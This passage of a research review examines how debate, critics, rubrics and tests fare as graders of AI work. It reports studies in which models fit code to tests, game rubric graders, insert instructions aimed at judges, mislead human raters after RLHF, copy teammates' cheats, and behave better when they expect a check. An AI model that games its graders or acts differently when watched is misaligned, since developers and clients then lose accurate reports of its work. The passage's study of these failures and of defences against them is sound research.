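The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that equally weights recognising right and wrong answers. In those pairings, false accepts fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and false rejects hardly changed. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One good critique may therefore be enough when people only need a verdict.

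In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked claims much less once a critic had given its opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarise. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update that adds a mathematics task, gives more weight to whether the judge is above a minimum level of ability. The original five pairings are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

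In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) again tested people, who chose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose a second time. About half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

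People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though people became more confident. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final 57.6% is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%.

After a debate, judges were right more often when they were confident. Across two of the experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% when the judge reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Judges were that confident in only 27.6% of verdicts, so an evaluator who relied on those alone would have to send most of the work to an expert.

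Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but reduced that of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them.

### When the more persuasive side is wrong

The main objection to debate is that a judge may choose the better speaker instead of the better answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on UK policies in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than these debaters did.

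The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone grading work beyond their own ability may be especially easy to mislead. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

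Defenders of debate can reply that these people heard only one side. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and using the one a judge would find most convincing. This made judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate, because persuasiveness helped the model defending the right answer more than its opponent.

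However, adding an opponent can create new problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer during training with a critic than without one. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

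A liar could also hide an error in an argument with many steps. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, a problem that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as an obfuscated argument. For example, an estimate of a company's losses might rest on 200 small assumptions that each look reasonable. Theorists have designed a version of debate, called prover-estimator debate, to protect honest debaters from this problem. But in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied trained models in such debates and found that they learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information.

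### Law and ethics without an answer key

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can tell whether debate led the judge to the right one. Elasky and colleagues describe the step from code and logic to work that is harder to check as a hypothesis. Even *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) used contract questions with fixed labels. Adding a model judge to two model advocates raised accuracy in all three set-ups, but this shows the value of the judge, not the debate.

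The results are most likely to carry over to legal questions that a document can settle, such as whether the hospital disputed its invoice. They are less likely to carry over to whether the hospital should pay anyway to keep a good supplier, because both answers may be defensible and no quotation from the contract can show that one is wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the choice between two immigration policies as a case where misleading arguments could let a compelling lie win.

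In the bus driver's case, a debate could remind the judge of the passengers or of patients who might start hiding their symptoms. It could also expose a false claim about how often seizures recur. But two judges who value confidentiality differently could still read the same debate and reach opposite verdicts.

Researchers could test part of this by planting mistakes, as OpenAI's contractors did with code. They could remove Carter's note from a good memo's analysis, or misstate a survival rate in the hospital-bed memo, then count how often readers notice with and without a critic. They would also need to include sound memos and count how often the critic leads readers to reject them.

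## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its grader?

The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to write longer and longer criticisms because long ones persuaded the judge. Something similar can happen whenever developers train a model on a grader's scores, whether the grader is a test suite, a rubric or a person. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A false accept during training therefore teaches the model to write more answers of the same kind, whereas in a benchmark it only makes one score slightly too high.

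### Choosing among the answers that pass

The trouble starts even before any training. Suppose a grader passes every correct answer and only 5% of wrong ones, and a model solves a hard task 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, all 10 correct answers pass, and so do about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. Someone who picks one of the passing answers at random gets a wrong one with probability

0.0495 / (0.01 + 0.0495) = 0.83

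More attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong passing answers in the same proportion. If the model solved the task half the time, only about 5% of the passing answers would be wrong, so the same grader can be reliable for a strong model and almost useless for a weak one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when tests accept some wrong answers, no number of attempts lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. In their experiments with short programming problems, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because the harm from wrong programs that passed soon outweighed the benefit of trying again.

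Suppose a developer trains the model to reproduce its passing answers in the same proportions. Its pass rate rises from 6% to 100%, but its accuracy rises only from 1% to 17%. A developer who watches only the pass rate will think the model solves the task every time. The grader's 5% error rate may also rise, because it is an average over the wrong answers the model wrote before training. If the wrong answers that pass share a trait, such as a confident tone, the model can learn to write most of its wrong answers that way.

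Quality can also fall while the score rises. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who trained models on the scores of a learned grader and checked them with a better grader. Beyond a certain point, training lowered the better grader's score.

### Programs written to fit their tests

SWE-bench's tests passed many wrong patches by accident, but a model can also write code to fit the tests instead of the task. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured this with programming tasks whose visible tests no correct program can pass, so any model that passes must have fitted its code to the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks (21.7%), while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All of Sonnet's passes came from the 90 tasks in which a single expected value was wrong, so its rate on those was 43%. These figures don't measure how many passes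 on ordinary tasks are undeserved, because a model that can solve a task honestly gains nothing from fitting its code to the tests.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found gaming in all three commercial coding agents it examined. Models that solved more problems generally gamed the tests less, but the researchers could not rule out that the gaming had only moved to harder tasks.

On large projects, the visible tests can become almost uninformative. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a hidden test did both in one query. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the agent Claude Code scored 43 to 48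 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how it searched for improvements. More rounds of improvement did not reliably close such gaps and sometimes widened the largest ones.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as gaming, which probably overstates the amount of gaming. Honest programmers also make mistakes when they combine features, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs. There is less doubt in some cases, such as that of an agent whose "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

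Gaming can also spread between agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass the test only by breaking their instructions, but they could also report the fault. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke their instructions. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted broke their instructions, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

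Agents seem to have cheated partly because they took acceptance as permission. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and no such message. But agents could also see in the record a method that worked when every honest solution failed, which may explain why rejection gave only limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

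Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and put a faulty test in every task, so teams working on ordinary projects may cheat much less often.

### Training on rubric scores

Legal and medical answers have no test suite, so developers have begun to train models on rubric scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way. A stronger model turned a reference answer for each medical or scientific question into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The small model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini used the rubric to give each answer one overall mark from 1 to 10.

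The researchers compared the rubric-trained model with one trained on marks from a judge that had no rubric. Rubric training raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both gains are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain could come from the model learning what this judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is firmer evidence because the test's questions have fixed answers.

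Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far stronger graders would confirm such gains. They trained a similar model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had three stronger models from different developers check the grading. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the grader had newly credited and measured the share of that credit that all three checkers rejected. The share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a more accurate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

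Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They marked a criterion as met when an answer satisfied only some of its parts, gave credit for content that an answer only implied, and accepted statements that were merely on the right topic. For example, a criterion might require the memo about Carter's debt to explain that a part payment restarts the six years only if the payment acknowledges the rest of the debt. A grader might pass a memo that mentions the payment but leaves out the condition, and training would then favour memos that leave it out.

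A better grader cannot make up for omissions in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the medical model trained with the stronger grader against the untrained version. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points better for completeness, but 0.85 points worse for factual correctness and 2.91 points worse for conciseness.

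The researchers suggest that the rubrics' weighting was the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts an answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, the researchers ran each training set-up only once, and the checkers, as language models, may share blind spots. Still, the same three models reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so a high rubric score did not guarantee an answer that they judged better without it.

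*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut, in which a model increasingly claimed during training that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. At one stage, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Model judges may also obey instructions placed inside an answer. Nagl cites tests in which such attacks succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time on average.

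### Tuning a prompt to a legal judge

A developer can also fit a model to a judge by rewriting the model's prompt, without changing the model itself. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with questions from Swiss law exams. Over six rounds, each of four models used a judge's feedback to improve its own prompt. One judge was strict and the other lenient. The table gives the gains in the strict judge's score, in points out of 100.

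| Model | Prompt tuned with the strict judge | Prompt tuned with the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 |

In the other direction, prompts tuned with the strict judge raised the lenient judge's score by only 1.0 to 5.8 points. Elganayni and colleagues conclude that strict feedback led to prompts that overfit to one judge. But a prompt overfitted to the strict judge should do best with that judge, and the table shows that this did not happen for three of the four models. These prompts may instead have overfitted mainly to the practice questions. One of them listed provisions to ignore if a case pointed to defamation, which would not help with a tax case. All the scores come from model judges, so the gains could also reflect preferences that both judges share and a law professor does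 not.

### Training on people's preferences

Developers also train models on human choices, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the training score.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model to satisfy human graders makes its wrong answers more convincing. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The share of output that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, depending on the set-up, but the output was hardly more often correct. In one set-up with stories, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before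 the model was trained and 65.1% afterwards. Some of the trained models' arguments used invented or selectively chosen evidence.

The experiment had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that it gave the reward model none of the stories. It gave the model in training only the beginning of each one, which was too little to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. That model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When the critics repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and minor corrections, the gaming disappeared. When they also supplied the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

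The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. The original figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but they are more relevant where neither the model nor its grader has the facts, such as when a client approves a model's memo and neither has seen the payment records.

### A broken test and a misled reader

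When a program passes a weak test suite, anyone can run it again on new inputs. Yu and colleagues found faults in many accepted SWE-bench patches this way. A failed test also identifies an input that the program handles incorrectly, so another programmer can confirm the fault. More tests can still miss a bug, but they take little effort to run, and their results don't depend on how convincing the code looks.

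A reader's approval looks the same whether sound reasons or a confident tone produced it. Suppose a model has learned in training that clients prefer legal advice without doubts. Its memo on Carter's debt leaves out a note in which Carter wrote, "This settles the matter." The client approves the memo and sues. If the court dismisses the claim, the client may blame the judge rather than the memo. A second reader with the same information would probably approve the memo too. A lawyer who read the payment records could find the omission, but the client's approval gives no one a reason to ask a lawyer.

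Rubrics fall somewhere in between. The checkers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study worked like additional tests, because they could reread an answer and show that it did not meet a written criterion. If the rubric lacks the relevant criterion, rereading the answer against it won't reveal the fault.

### Held-out graders, fresh tasks and audits

One defence is a held-out grader, which plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and a stronger one grade the same answers, and measures how many criteria the first passes and the second rejects. The researchers caution that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". It can't catch mistakes it shares with the training judge, and none of the 26 judges in the Thai bar-exam study reproduced the minority examiner's reading. A held-out grader also loses its independence if developers keep using it to make decisions. Someone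 who trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one this grader scores highest is also selecting for wrong answers that the grader accepts.

Developers can also make the training grader harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random in each training step, so the model doesn't always train on the same list. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, and *OPD Before RL* regrades answers with a judge that must quote supporting text. In ordinary training, nobody has a complete list of the judge's biases. To study how gaming begins, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge and tracked when a model started to exploit them.

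Stopping training early can limit the damage. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training score kept rising. A developer needs an independent measure to notice the peak. HealthBench is only partly independent, because about three-quarters of its rubric weight rewards answers for containing something.

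Fresh tasks expose memorised answers and code that fits only particular tests. They are less useful against habits that work on any task, such as padding an answer with extra facts. Gaming can also carry over to new tasks. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty.

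Expert audits are most efficient when they concentrate on high-scoring answers. In the toy case with a 1% success rate, an expert will find about 17 false accepts by checking 20 passing answers, compared with about one by checking 20 random attempts. Finding no errors in 20 passing answers is less conclusive, since that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Experts can catch errors that a model judge misses. The Polish examining committee, for example, failed three judgments that GPT-4o had marked highly. But experts need enough time and access to the underlying documents.

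### Good work when nobody seems to be checking

These defences all test the work a model does when someone grades it. To see whether the prospect of a check changes that work, Ghosh added one sentence to Claude Sonnet 5.5's instructions on 60 of the impossible tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks on which the model gamed the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 of 60 |
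| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 of 60 |

Performance on the normal versions of the tasks did not change. The model could therefore leave the tests alone, but it did so more often when it had reason to expect a check. The plain rule had the largest effect, so unclear instructions about what the user wanted may have caused some of the gaming.

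A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to do what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a coding task.

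| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader shifted the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. An evaluator who tested only the late copy that believed its grader was honest would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have judged it trustworthy. The released o3 had further training, so these rates don't describe it. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen the tendency, because working out what the grader wants is useful in many kinds of task. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simplified mathematical model to derive a similar prediction, that more varied training makes this strategy more likely to dominate.

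The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Some models still recognised that they were being tested. One reasoned that graders would reward siding with the users, so it gave the answer the evaluators hoped for while still trying to please a grader. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit biases in reward models. The model withstood black-box red-teaming, in which testers try to expose bad behaviour using only prompts and outputs.

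Evaluators can compare a model's work with and without signs of a check, and a clear difference, like Sonnet's, shows that the signs affect the work. If there is no difference, the model may work equally well whether or not it is being checked, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators can't tell which from the outputs alone. Someone who can check a particular program or memo doesn't need to know, but a law firm does if it relies on a model's test scores for thousands of memos nobody will check.
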